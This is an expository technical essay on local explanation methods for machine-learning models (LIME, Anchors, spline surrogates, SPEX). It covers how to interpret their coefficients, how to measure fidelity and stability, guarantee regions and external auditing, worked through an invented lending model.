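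With only ten inputs per dataset, the individual differences are uncertain. On COMPAS, for example, the standard deviation was 0.239 for LIME and 0.130 for the exact method. But the direction of the differences was consistent, and the comparison is reasonably fair to LIME because the anchored methods did not optimise relevance directly.

LIME's relevance error was higher because it chose less decisive features. Unless weights cancel, relevance depends only on which features are on the list. Changing the constant would be enough to make LIME's surrogate equal f(x), but the same samples would still match x, so the relevance error would not change. Anchoring presumably helps by favouring features that account for this prediction over those that account for variation across the neighbourhood.

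The samples are also unrealistic, even for LIME. Koriche and colleagues split most numerical features into four ranges, write a yes/no statement for each range, and flip the statements independently. A sample can therefore have an income in two ranges, or in none. At σ = 1, about 60% of samples have this problem for any given four-range feature. The results therefore reflect the networks' behavior on impossible inputs at least as much as on possible people. K is also the number of statements, not features, so two of the five items on a list may be about income.

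### If-then rules

Anchors, the rule-based method from LIME's inventors, is designed for relevance. It returns a set of conditions that x satisfies, such as "contains 'not' and contains 'bad'", with an estimate of how often f gives samples that satisfy them the same decision as x. This figure is the rule's precision, which equals one minus the relevance error. The search starts with short rules, keeps the most promising ones and adds one condition at a time until the estimated precision passes the user's threshold.

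A rule makes clear which inputs it applies to, but it doesn't show the size or direction of each feature's effect. The number of features, K, is also not fixed. Koriche and colleagues note that a rule can always reach perfect precision by listing every feature of x, but then it applies only to x. They also note that the search is not guaranteed to find a short rule when one exists.

### Surrogates that bend

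A linear surrogate has one slope per feature, so it describes f poorly when f responds differently to increases and decreases in a feature. For an applicant of the invented lender who earns exactly 4, each unit of income lost lowers the score by 0.1, while extra income has no effect. A straight line fitted to incomes evenly spread around 4 has a slope of 0.05, which understates the effect of a decrease and overstates the effect of an increase.

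*Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* proposes PL-LIME, which fits each feature's effect with connected straight pieces anchored at x. A bend at x would give this applicant the two correct slopes. To keep the explanation short, PL-LIME first estimates the effects and then multiplies each one by a factor that can shrink it to zero. Both stages are fitted to the same objective. In the paper's experiments, PL-LIME had higher fidelity and stability than LIME. The reader has to take in more than one number per feature, but this is a small drawback, and an applicant who can only raise their income gets the slope for increases.

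*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) proposes HF-LIME, whose surrogate is a spline that can bend at several points. The spline is built from hinge functions, such as max(0, 4 − income), which are zero on one side of a point and sloped on the other. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features. HF-LIME also samples directly from a ball around x, as the earlier method LEMON does with a linear surrogate.

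Across five datasets, three kinds of model and six kernel widths, HF-LIME's error was on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so most of the improvement came from better sampling and a smaller part from the spline's bends. However, for a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, at LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's error was higher than LEMON's (0.287 versus 0.228).

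Shrestha and colleagues say that a spline is about as interpretable as a line, but they did not test this with readers, and their summary of it can mislead. HF-LIME gives each feature a single number by combining the coefficients of all the hinges that involve it. The income part of the invented lender's score is exactly 0.4 − 0.1 × max(0, 4 − income). The only coefficient is −0.1, so the summary would give income a negative number even though a higher income raises the score. Readers have to see the hinges themselves to avoid this mistake.

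*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a tree. It first trains an ordinary decision tree on the samples. It then makes each yes/no split gradual, so that a value just above the threshold counts as only slightly above it, and adjusts all the splits together to reduce the error. This surrogate had a higher R² than linear LIME on seven of eight datasets. R² rose most on California house prices, from 0.297 to 0.960. It fell on the eighth dataset, house prices in Ames, Iowa, from 0.865 to 0.713.

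An ordinary tree is easy to read because each input follows one path of yes/no answers to one result. If the splits are gradual, an input near a threshold partly follows several paths, and the output blends their results. The explanation can still report the main path as a rule, but that rule no longer fully determines the surrogate's output. The tree's explanations also varied more between runs than the linear surrogate's on all eight datasets, though on several the difference was very small.

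### Combinations of words in long inputs

Bends do not help with text, where a word is either present or absent. The difficulty with text is that a word's effect can depend on other words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a review that contains "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately give positive weights to "never" and "fails", although neither word is praise on its own.

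An idealised version shows how badly a weighted sum can fit. Suppose the model scores the sentence +1 when both words are present or both are masked, and −1 when only one is present. If all four cases are equally common, the best linear surrogate gives both words a weight of zero and explains none of the variation, although a single term for the pair would explain all of it.

SPEX adds such terms for sets of any size. Its surrogate is

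g(z′) = Σ over sets T of F(T) · (−1)^(number of masked words in T)

where F(T) is the coefficient of the set T, and nearly all the coefficients are zero. The challenge is to find the others, since a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. SPEX doesn't test them one by one. It borrows from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal. By choosing which words to mask according to such a code, it can work out which sets have large coefficients from the pattern of changes in f's output. This depends on there being few important sets, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail otherwise.

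On long inputs, SPEX reproduced the outputs of language models up to about 20% more faithfully than methods that score words or sentences separately. But it needs around 20,000 queries for an input of 100 features, which takes a lot of compute with a large model.

ProxySPEX reduces the number of queries by about a factor of ten. In sentiment analysis and image captioning, Butler and colleagues found that when a set of features is important, the smaller sets made by leaving out one member are also important over 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees are good at learning this kind of structure, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on masked inputs and then extracts the important sets from the trees. Averaged over four datasets, it was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a lasso without interactions. As the number of queries grew, ProxySPEX continued to improve after the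 lasso had stopped.

These surrogates are sparse only in comparison with the number of possible sets. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to keep the fidelity of its trees, far more than the four or five reasons a refusal notice can hold. A coefficient is also harder to interpret than a word's weight, because its contribution changes sign whenever one more word in the set is masked. Kang and colleagues concede that inspecting the interactions by hand can be slow. Interactions would also weaken the guarantee for anchored explanations. Koriche and colleagues note that their bound extends to pairs of features, but the exponent doubles, so for five pairs at σ = 1 the factor rises from 4.8 to about 23.

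A developer may still find the extra detail worthwhile. Kang and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o mini on an altered version of the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley away from five people. In the altered version the trolley is already heading away from them, so there is no reason to pull the lever, but the model answered wrongly 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed more of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley" than to any other words. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, the two occurrences of "trolley" together with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle rather than the altered one.

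## Reading a coefficient: a worked example

With its default settings for tables, LIME reports lines such as "income between 2 and 4: −0.05". In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg derive the value this number approaches as the number of samples grows, and that value is not a slope. A negative number therefore does not mean that extra income lowers the score.

### A difference between two averages

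When the kernel width is large, the coefficient of feature j is

β_j = p/(p − 1) × (average of f when feature j is in x's bin − average of f overall)

where p is the number of bins, four by default. The averages are over LIME's samples, in which the other features can take values from anywhere in the training data's range.

The factor p/(p − 1) corrects for the overall average including x's own bin, so the coefficient is the average of f in x's bin minus its average in the other bins. Suppose the average scores in the four income bins are 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60, from lowest income to highest, and the applicant is in the second. The other three average 0.50, so the coefficient is 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05, which is negative even though the average score rises with income.

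At smaller widths, the coefficient is still a difference between two averages, but samples that resemble x on the other features get more weight. The default width is close to the large-width case, since with ten features the weighting raises the share of samples in x's bin only from 25% to about 26%.

### One slope, several coefficients

If f is linear and has slope λ_j for feature j, the formula becomes

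β_j = λ_j × (1/(p − 1)) × Σ_b (μ_own − μ_b)

where μ_b is the average value of the feature among the samples in bin b, and μ_own is that average for x's own bin. The coefficient is proportional to the slope, but it also depends on which bin x falls in.

If a feature's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, four bins have averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A person at 1 is in the third bin. The differences between that bin's average and each of the four averages sum to 10 + 5 + 0 − 5 = 10, and dividing by three gives a coefficient of 3.33λ. With five bins, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The same person is in the middle bin, where the differences cancel, so the coefficient is zero.

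| Person's value | Coefficient with four bins | Coefficient with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| −7 | −10λ | −10λ |
| −1 | −3.33λ | 0 |
| 1 | +3.33λ | 0 |
| 7 | +10λ | +10λ |

The model is the same throughout, and raising the feature by one unit adds λ to each person's score. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this test on a linear model with ten features. Changing from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero for the input they explained.

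As the bins get narrower, the coefficient approaches λ times the difference between the person's value and the average value, so it still isn't a slope. A person at −1 would get −λ and a person at 1 would get +λ. Kernel SHAP gives exactly this limit for a linear model.

### What this means for advice

An applicant cannot tell from the sign of a bin coefficient whether to raise or lower the feature. Suppose λ is positive and the applicant is at −1, where the coefficient under four bins is −3.33λ. Moving up one bin would add 5λ to the score on average, moving up two would add 10λ, and moving down one would subtract 5λ. These three changes average to a gain of 3.33λ, which is the coefficient with its sign reversed. An applicant who lowered the feature because the coefficient is negative would lose points.

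A positive coefficient can also mislead the person at 1, who might conclude that this feature is already in their favour and that they can ignore it. But raising it would help them as much as it would help anyone else.

A feature can affect the prediction even if its coefficient is zero. For someone in the middle of five bins, the gains from moving up and the losses from moving down cancel out. LIME usually lists only the features with the largest coefficients, so such a feature may not appear in the explanation.

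The same thing can happen with the invented lender, whose score is min(income, 4)/10, plus 0.3 if credit utilisation is at most 0.5. Suppose incomes in the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 8 and utilisation from 0 to 1. The income part of the score averages 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 in the four income bins. The refused applicant, with an income of 3, is in the second bin. The other three bins also average 0.3, so income gets a coefficient of zero, even though the score rises by 0.1 per unit of income at that point.

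The applicant's utilisation of 0.9 is in the top bin, where the utilisation part of the score is 0. That part is 0.3, 0.3 and 0 in the other bins, an average of 0.2, so the coefficient is −0.2. The coefficient correctly identifies utilisation as the problem, but no change to utilisation would raise the score by 0.2. Reducing utilisation to 0.7 moves the applicant out of the top bin but leaves the score unchanged, while reducing it to 0.5 raises the score by 0.3. The applicant can find out which changes work only if someone queries f at the new values.

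### A surrogate without bins

An analyst who wants slopes can fit the surrogate to the features' numerical values instead of to bins. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues analyse a version of this called C-LIME. It draws samples from a bell curve centred on x, gives them equal weight and fits a linear surrogate with no limit on the number of features. With enough samples, the weight of feature j is

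cov(f(a), a_j)/σ²

where a is a random sample, cov is the covariance and σ is the standard deviation of the samples. They prove that this equals the average slope of f over the samples. In the linear example, everyone gets λ.

C-LIME's weights also change gradually as x changes, if the slope of f has an upper limit. The default coefficients can jump between nearby points. For example, with four bins, a person at −0.01 gets a coefficient of −3.33λ and a person at 0.01 gets +3.33λ.

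For the invented lender, C-LIME with narrow sampling gives income a positive weight and utilisation almost none, as does the surrogate fitted in a small region around the applicant. Both measure local slopes, so they pick up income but miss utilisation, which decides the application. The default picks up utilisation and misses income.

To get slopes around x from the LIME software, the user has to turn the bins off and change a second setting. With only the bins off, according to LIME's documentation, the software centres its samples on the average of the training data. Patel (2026) notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that turning the bins off also changes the units. Each coefficient becomes a slope per standard deviation of the training data, so a weight of 0.05 for age means 0.05 per standard deviation of age, not per year.

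Fit is a poor guide for choosing whether to use bins. Patel explained a random forest's income predictions for 120 people in a census dataset. The median R² was 0.545 without bins and about 0.62 with them. An analyst who chose bins for their higher R² would get coefficients that are harder to use as advice.

### When the kernel width changes the sign

The kernel width cancels out in the linear formula, as it does for any model that adds up a separate effect for each feature. The width matters when the effect of one feature depends on other features, because it determines how closely the samples resemble x on those features.

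Suppose a lender's model uses only the repayment term and the size of the loan, each divided into four bins. A short term adds 1 to the score if the loan is in the smallest quarter and subtracts 1 if the loan is larger. Longer terms have no effect. An applicant asks for a small loan over a short term, so the short term is an advantage. But at the default width (about 1.22 for two features), only about 32% of the weighted samples are small loans, so the coefficient for a short term is 0.32 − 0.68, or about −0.37 using the unrounded shares. At a width of 0.5, small loans make up 71% of the weighted samples and the coefficient is about +0.42.

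Garreau and von Luxburg found a sign change of this kind in a model trained on wine data, and called it worrying. Such changes may be common. In *Regional Explanations* (2026), Amoukou and Brunel explained a random forest's predictions on a German credit dataset at two kernel widths, one half as large as the other, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these changes may be due to sampling noise, since a coefficient near zero can change sign between two runs at the same width.

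Garreau and von Luxburg suggest a large width to avoid such changes and consider the default satisfactory. Kopper instead advises using the smallest width that gives stable coefficients. A large width does stabilize the coefficients, but in the loan example they have the wrong sign for this applicant, because most of the samples represent people asking for larger loans.

A wide kernel can also give a feature a nonzero coefficient where f is flat. Suppose f has two features with four bins each, and equals 1 in just one of the sixteen combinations and 0 otherwise. Someone might be in that combination's bin on the first feature but at the far end of the range on the second. At a large width, their coefficient for the first feature is 0.25, even though no small change to either feature would affect their score. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that such alignments are rarer when there are many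 features.

Their earlier paper *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) found that the width alone could reduce a feature's coefficient to zero, even in a linear model. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the coefficients at a width of 1 were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the slopes are equally steep. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero. That analysis used a modified LIME that weighted samples by their distance from x. Default LIME weights them by how many of their bins differ from those of x, so the width cannot remove a feature from the explanation of a linear model, though the choice of bins still can.

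### The reassuring results, and their assumptions

Some of the findings support using LIME for debugging. Under the formula, a feature that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero because f has the same average in every bin of that feature. A coefficient clearly different from zero therefore shows that f uses the feature somewhere in the range that LIME samples.

Small changes to the model also have small effects on the explanation. Each coefficient is a difference between two averages of f, so if retraining never changes a score by more than 0.01, no coefficient can change by more than 0.02. The coefficients are additive too, so if f is the average of many trees, as in a random forest, its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

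Everyone in the same bins gets the same explanation, which is a drawback when their scores differ. But it also means that small changes in x don't affect the explanation unless they move a feature into another bin.

These results depend on several assumptions, most of which are mild:

- f is bounded, which is nearly always true over the finite range that the bins cover.
- x lies within that range. The theorem does not cover an applicant whose income is higher than any in the training data.
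- The regression has no penalty on the size of the weights. The software does apply a small one (ridge regression), but with 5,000 samples it makes almost no difference unless the kernel is narrow.
- There are enough samples. At widths below 1 and with more than about ten features, the theorem requires so many that it is hard to apply.
- All features are numerical. For a category such as occupation, the software samples by frequency, so the comparison is mainly with the common alternatives.

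The analysis also assumes that the surrogate uses every feature, but in ordinary use LIME selects only some of them. According to its documentation, by default LIME adds features one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer, and otherwise keeps those with the largest weights. LIME draws the features independently, so selection mainly affects which coefficients the reader sees and barely changes their values.

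### Coefficients for words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, derive a similar result for text, also without feature selection. At a large width, a word's coefficient is roughly proportional to the difference between the average of f when that word is present and the typical average when some other word is present. The sign can again depend on the width. In one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2 (the default is 0.25).

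For a linear model, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the word's weight in the model times its TF-IDF value, which is high for words that are frequent in the text but rare in other texts. TF-IDF is never negative, so the coefficient has the same sign as the model's weight. The sign is easier to interpret than for tabular data because LIME only deletes words. But the samples contain no new words, so the coefficients give no information about words the writer could add.

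## Measuring whether the surrogate matches the model

A coefficient is evidence about f only if g reproduces f's outputs, so an analyst should check how well the two agree before reading anything into the weights. The check needs nothing beyond more queries to f:

1. State the neighbourhood, including the sampling method and the kernel width.
2. Draw new samples from it that played no part in fitting g, and query f on each one.
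3. Compute the weighted R² and the root mean squared error (RMSE).
4. Compare g's output at x with f(x).
5. Report all of these results together with K, the kernel width and the number of samples.

The two scores are

R² = 1 − Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − f̄)²

RMSE = √[ Σ π_x(z)(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π_x(z) ]

where f̄ is the weighted average of f over the samples. An R² of 1 means that g matches f on every sample, and 0 means that g does no better than always predicting the average. A negative value means that it does worse. RMSE is in the same units as the score, so the analyst can compare it with the distance to the decision threshold. If an applicant is 0.2 below the threshold and the RMSE is also 0.2, the surrogate is a poor guide to which changes would get them approved.

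Step 4 is necessary because both scores are averages and can look good even when g is wrong about the person it is supposed to explain. Burger tested LIME on 250 predictions from a census dataset and found a mean squared error of about 0.017 on held-out samples and an average error of about 0.09 at x itself. About 18% of the surrogates' outputs on those samples were below 0 or above 1, so they could not be valid probabilities.

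### Why the fitting samples flatter the surrogate

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating a surrogate's faithfulness on the samples used to fit it, and showing the user the result. This estimate is too high because the regression also fits chance patterns in those samples. Suppose f varies so irregularly over the neighbourhood that none of 20 features predicts it. A linear surrogate fitted to 50 samples will still have an average R² of about 20/49, or 0.41, on those samples, but its R² on fresh samples will usually be below zero.

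With 5,000 samples the same calculation gives 0.004, so the overestimate of fidelity hardly matters for a small table at LIME's default settings. It matters when the analyst can run only a few hundred queries, or when a narrow kernel gives only a few samples significant weight. Choosing the best K features on the same samples increases this overestimate.

The standard remedy in machine learning is to hold some samples back. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) say in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that, as far as they know, implementations of LIME don't do this. Shrestha and colleagues went further when they tested HF-LIME, generating 50,000 samples within a stated radius of x and computing the RMSE on those.

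### One surrogate, two neighbourhoods

A fidelity score depends on both the surrogate and the neighbourhood used to measure it. The invented lender shows how much the neighbourhood matters. The lender scores an applicant as min(income, 4)/10, plus 0.3 if utilisation is at most 0.5. The refused applicant has an income of 3 and a utilisation of 0.9.

Take two linear surrogates. The first is the earlier one, which the analyst fitted to incomes from 2.5 to 3.5 and utilisations from 0.8 to 1:

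g = 0.1 × income

The analyst fits the second to incomes from 0 to 8 and utilisations from 0 to 1, spread evenly, and gets

g = 0.475 + 0.05 × income − 0.45 × utilisation

At x, the first gives 0.3, which is correct, and the second gives 0.475 + 0.15 − 0.405 = 0.22. With a very large number of fresh samples, all weighted equally, the scores are:

| Surrogate | R², narrow region | RMSE, narrow region | R², wide region | RMSE, wide region | Error at x |
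|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the narrow region | 1.00 | 0 | −0.06 | 0.204 | 0 |
| Fitted to the wide region | −7.7 | 0.085 | 0.77 | 0.095 | 0.08 |

Each surrogate looks accurate in the region where the analyst fitted it and useless in the other region. So if a paper reports an R² of 1.00 for one method and 0.77 for another, each computed on that method's own samples, it has not shown that the first method is better.

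The second row also shows why both scores are worth reporting. The wide surrogate's RMSE is slightly lower in the narrow region than in the wide one, yet its R² there is −7.7. This is because f barely varies in the narrow region. An error of about 0.08 is modest on the lender's scale, but it is nearly three times the standard deviation of f there (0.029). RMSE matters more to an applicant who wants to know roughly what they would score, while someone who wants to know which of two small changes helps more needs a surrogate with a good R².

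Distant samples can also hide a poor fit close to x. In one of Burger's tests, most evaluation samples lay farther from x, where the surrogate agreed better with the model, and they dominated the average. Reporting the error separately at several distances would reveal the poor fit.

### Other scores called fidelity

Some published fidelity scores do not measure how well a surrogate matches the model. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, report a SHAP fidelity of 1.00 for a neural network that detects faults in power systems, and conclude that the explanations are faithful. Their formula adds up the attributions for each explained input and compares the total with f's output for that input. SHAP attributions add up to that output by construction, so a score of 1.00 confirms the arithmetic and gives no information about any other input. For LIME, they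 use a weighted R² over perturbed samples, so the two fidelity scores are not comparable.

Another family of tests removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how f's output changes. These tests assess the ranking without using g's predictions. But *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a removal score of about 0.62 for a boosted-tree model whether the test removed the top 3 features or the top 82, and SHAP and LIME scored the same. A score that stays constant can't show whether the highest-ranked features matter most to f.

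### Tests with a known answer

For most black boxes nobody knows the true reasons for a prediction, so researchers sometimes test explanation methods on models simple enough to read. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. They limited the models to at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words each prediction used. They then used LIME to generate ten-word explanations, with 15,000 samples for each, and measured how many of the words used by the model appeared. LIME recovered over 90% of them on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews.

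A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse than LIME on the decision trees, because removing a single word often doesn't change a tree's output. LIME removes many words at once, so it can detect words that matter only in combination.

The result is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words when there are few of them and the explanation has room for them all, but weaker evidence about anything else. Recall does not penalise irrelevant words in the remaining places, and it ignores the size and sign of the weights. The models were also much simpler than the ones people usually need LIME for.

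Han and colleagues ran a stricter test that compares the surrogate's weights with the model's own. They trained a linear regression to predict countries' life expectancy from 20 numerical features and explained 100 of its predictions. Methods based on slopes at or around x recovered the model's weights. LIME and Kernel SHAP, in versions that switch features off by setting them to zero, returned each weight multiplied by the feature's value. That product measures how much the feature contributes compared with a value of zero, not the effect of increasing it by one unit.

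More recent evaluations, such as those by Shrestha and colleagues in 2025 and Burger in 2026, measure how well the surrogate agrees with f's outputs, which doesn't require a known answer. This allows tests on realistic models but doesn't show whether the surrogate picked the right features. In Burger's census experiment, LIME and a reference sampling method gave the most weight to different features in 90% of cases, and an output score alone isn't enough to tell which method's list of features is right.

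### Explainers as local approximations

Han and colleagues offer a reason why explainers disagree so often. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear g to f around x, and differ only in the samples they use and in whether they match g to f's outputs or to its slopes.

| Method | Samples | What g matches |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Features switched off at random, weighted by closeness to x | Outputs |
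| Kernel SHAP | Features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | x plus random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus random noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | x plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Copies of x scaled down by every factor from 1 to 0 | Slopes |
| Gradient × Input | Copies of x scaled down very slightly | Slopes |

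Han and colleagues point out that when LIME's surrogate g takes yes/no inputs and the model f takes continuous ones, g does not, strictly speaking, approximate f, because the two functions have different domains.

From this view they derive what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well a model g in G matches f in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This follows from the definition, because every g in G differs from f by at least d(f, G) at some input, so its worst error is at least that large in any neighbourhood that includes that input.

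For the invented lender, d(f, G) is at least 0.15 if G contains only linear models. The score jumps by 0.3 when utilisation falls to 0.5, and a linear model is continuous, so its error must be at least 0.15 on one side of the jump. If f were linear, d(f, G) would be zero and one surrogate could match f everywhere.

The theorem does not specify how far away the bad neighbourhood is. If that neighbourhood consists of inputs that nobody will ever have, as it may, the failure is harmless. In practice, the theorem rules out searching for an explainer that is best in general. Two explainers that disagree may each be accurate on their own samples.

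Which explainer performs best also depends largely on the test. On a neural network trained on the life-expectancy data, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion and the two scaling methods did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

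Han and colleagues recommend noise-based methods for continuous data because these methods recover a linear model's weights. Recovering those weights is a sensible minimum requirement, but it does not show which method to use when f is far from linear or when the person is considering a large change.

### Marking where a surrogate holds

An average score does not show which inputs the surrogate is right about. Two methods from 2024 attach a region to the explanation that is meant to identify those inputs.

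Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, look for the largest box around x, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which g is within a chosen tolerance of f. They require at least 99% of the box's volume to meet the tolerance, with 99% confidence. A single box can be tested by drawing 459 random points from it and rejecting the box if g misses the tolerance at any of them. If less than 99% of the volume met the tolerance, the chance of all 459 points passing would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or just under 1%. Because the search tests many candidate boxes, each test has to be somewhat stricter.

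Finding a large box is hard. Havasi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries needed to get within a fixed factor of the largest box grows like the number of ways to choose half of the features, which is about 155 million for 30 features. Their algorithm looks for a good box, not necessarily the largest. It first finds how far each feature can move on its own, then gradually merges features into larger groups, searching only within the limits already found. At each step it samples points, finds a large box that contains no known failures, and tests it. If the test finds new failures, the algorithm adds them to the known ones and searches again.

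On five small datasets with 4 to 30 features, where f was a random forest and g was linear, this method took between 16,000 and 245,000 queries per explanation on average. Growing a box outwards from x took between 187,000 and 1.7 million queries and found much smaller boxes. On the diabetes data, the first method's boxes were typically about 20,000 times larger by volume. The boxes can also be used to detect a misleading explanation. When g gave zero weight to a feature that f used, the box was much narrower along that feature than when f also ignored it.

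Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for a cube centred on x instead. Their algorithm uses a fixed number of queries to search a candidate cube for a point where g is too far from f. It then tries a smaller cube if it finds such a point and a larger one if it doesn't. The simplest version searches at random. An adaptive version scatters starting points, samples around each, and repeatedly drops the half of them where g fits best, so that the remaining queries go where a failure is most likely.

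The certificate is only as reliable as the search for failures. If g fails in 0.1% of the cube, 1,000 random queries will miss every failure 37% of the time, while 10,000 will miss them all less than once in 20,000 attempts. On artificial functions with up to 10,000 dimensions and a known true width, all the versions came close to that width when allowed enough queries. With ten proposed cubes and 10,000 queries for each, the method can use 100,000 queries, about as many as a guarantee box.

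Some of these queries can be saved by reusing a certified explanation for other people inside its region. On home-equity credit data, Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate that reusing LIME explanations this way would save about 80% of the queries. They also found that LIME's regions were usually much wider than SHAP's. SHAP matched f at x but soon became less accurate away from it, whereas LIME was often slightly wrong at x but stayed about as accurate farther out. For one applicant, LIME was too inaccurate even at x to get any region. However, these experiments used a generous tolerance, allowing g to differ from f by up to 0.25.

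With the invented lender's first surrogate, 0.1 × income, and a tolerance of 0.05, the guarantee box covers incomes up to about 4.5 and utilisations above about 0.5. Its edges are informative because they are close to where extra income stops helping and where lower utilisation starts to help. A cube can extend only 0.4 in each direction before it reaches the jump in utilisation, so it covers only incomes from 2.6 to 3.4. Measuring income in different units would change the cube but not the box.

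Neither kind of region gives an individual a guarantee. Havasi and colleagues measure the 99% by volume, as if every point in the box were equally likely, but real people may be concentrated in the remaining 1%. Günther and colleagues prove a related result about the if-then rules that Anchors returns. If f could be an arbitrarily deep decision tree, a rule that holds without exception is informative by their definition, but one that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers is not, because the exceptions could include any finite set of people. Certainty is a high standard, and odds of 99% are still useful to someone who may end up anywhere in the region.

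Dhurandhar and colleagues show that if the slope of the model f never exceeds a known limit and the surrogate g equals f at x, the analyst can certify without any queries that g stays within a chosen tolerance of f in a small region around x. The region's radius is the tolerance divided by the sum of that limit and the steepness of g. For example, if the tolerance is 0.05 and the limit and steepness are both 0.1, the radius is 0.25.

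### Checking from the outside

All these checks require querying f, which the people affected by a decision usually cannot do. They also cannot just trust the model owner's fidelity report, because the owner can manipulate an explainer so that its output misrepresents what the model does.

People who have received decisions and explanations can pool them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, examine how much this would help. In their setting, an auditor has a random sample of people, with the decision and explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region around the person and a simple rule that is supposed to predict f's decisions inside it. The auditor can test a person's explanation only by checking whether its rule correctly predicts the decisions for other people in the sample who fall into the same region. The auditor aims to estimate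 the share of people whose explanations have an error rate above some limit.

The sample size an auditor needs depends on λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the sample must be roughly proportional to 1/λ. With a smaller sample, any auditing method will give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and some set of explanations. This is true even if every explanation is just a box in which everyone supposedly gets the same decision. They also give a method that succeeds with a sample of roughly that order.

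If each region contains one person in a hundred, 1,000 pooled cases provide about ten neighbours for each explanation, but if each contains one in a million, getting ten neighbours takes about ten million cases. The harder part of the proof is showing that the auditor cannot avoid needing this many cases by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show this by constructing models for which a handful of points from a region carries no information.

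The regions that explanations cover tend to shrink as the number of features grows. In one example, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and f gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation of a ball-shaped region is either wrong for at least a sixth of the people in it or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. That is about one person in 20,000 for ten features and less than one in a billion for twenty.

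These are worst-case results, so it may still be possible to audit some lenders. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think rules from Anchors, which is designed to find large regions, can be audited on tables with few features. Their framework does not cover SHAP, which specifies neither a region nor a rule for other people. An ordinary LIME explanation lists features and weights but does not specify where they are supposed to hold, so pooling these lists would not be enough even with a very large sample. Publishing a guarantee region with each explanation would at least give outsiders a claim to test.

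Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that the way forward is an independent auditor with more access to the model, but they leave open what kind of access. Permission to query f would be enough to remove the main obstacle, because the auditor could make up inputs inside a region instead of waiting for real people who fall there. Testing a single guarantee box would take 459 queries, however rare such people are. The auditor would still need some data on real applicants to know which parts of the box matter, and some assurance that the model being queried is the one used to make decisions.

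## Measuring whether the explanation stays the same

An explanation can change when the analyst repeats the procedure with new random samples, when the input changes slightly, or when someone uses a different method or settings. Each kind of change needs its own test, and published scores can mix them up. For example, Nanduri and colleagues define a score for how much LIME's weights vary over ten runs, but the 0.998 they report for their fault detector is a SHAP score that measures how little the attributions change when the input does.

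### Repeated runs on the same input

LIME draws new samples each time it runs, so its list of features can change even if nothing else does. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast-cancer dataset, with 1,000 samples per run and K = 5. Only three features appeared consistently.

Some of this variation comes from choosing features with the lasso. Zhou and colleagues also tested the lasso on a noiseless linear model with three independent features, weighted 1, 0.75 and 0.7. With 1,000 samples, it added the third feature before the second in about 20% of runs, so an explanation limited to two features would have listed the wrong pair.

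An analyst can measure the variation as follows:

1. Run the explainer on the same input at least 20 times, changing only the random seed.
2. Record the share of runs in which each feature enters the top K.
3. Record the mean and standard deviation of each feature's weight, and how often its sign changes.
4. Report these figures with K, the kernel width and the number of samples.

The seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator. Fixing it makes every run draw the same samples, which hides the variation without reducing it. A feature that enters the top five in 55% of runs with different seeds will then appear either every time or never, depending on the arbitrary choice of seed. Recording the seed still helps to reproduce an explanation that someone has already received.

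Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, condense repeated runs into two indices, each from 0 to 100:

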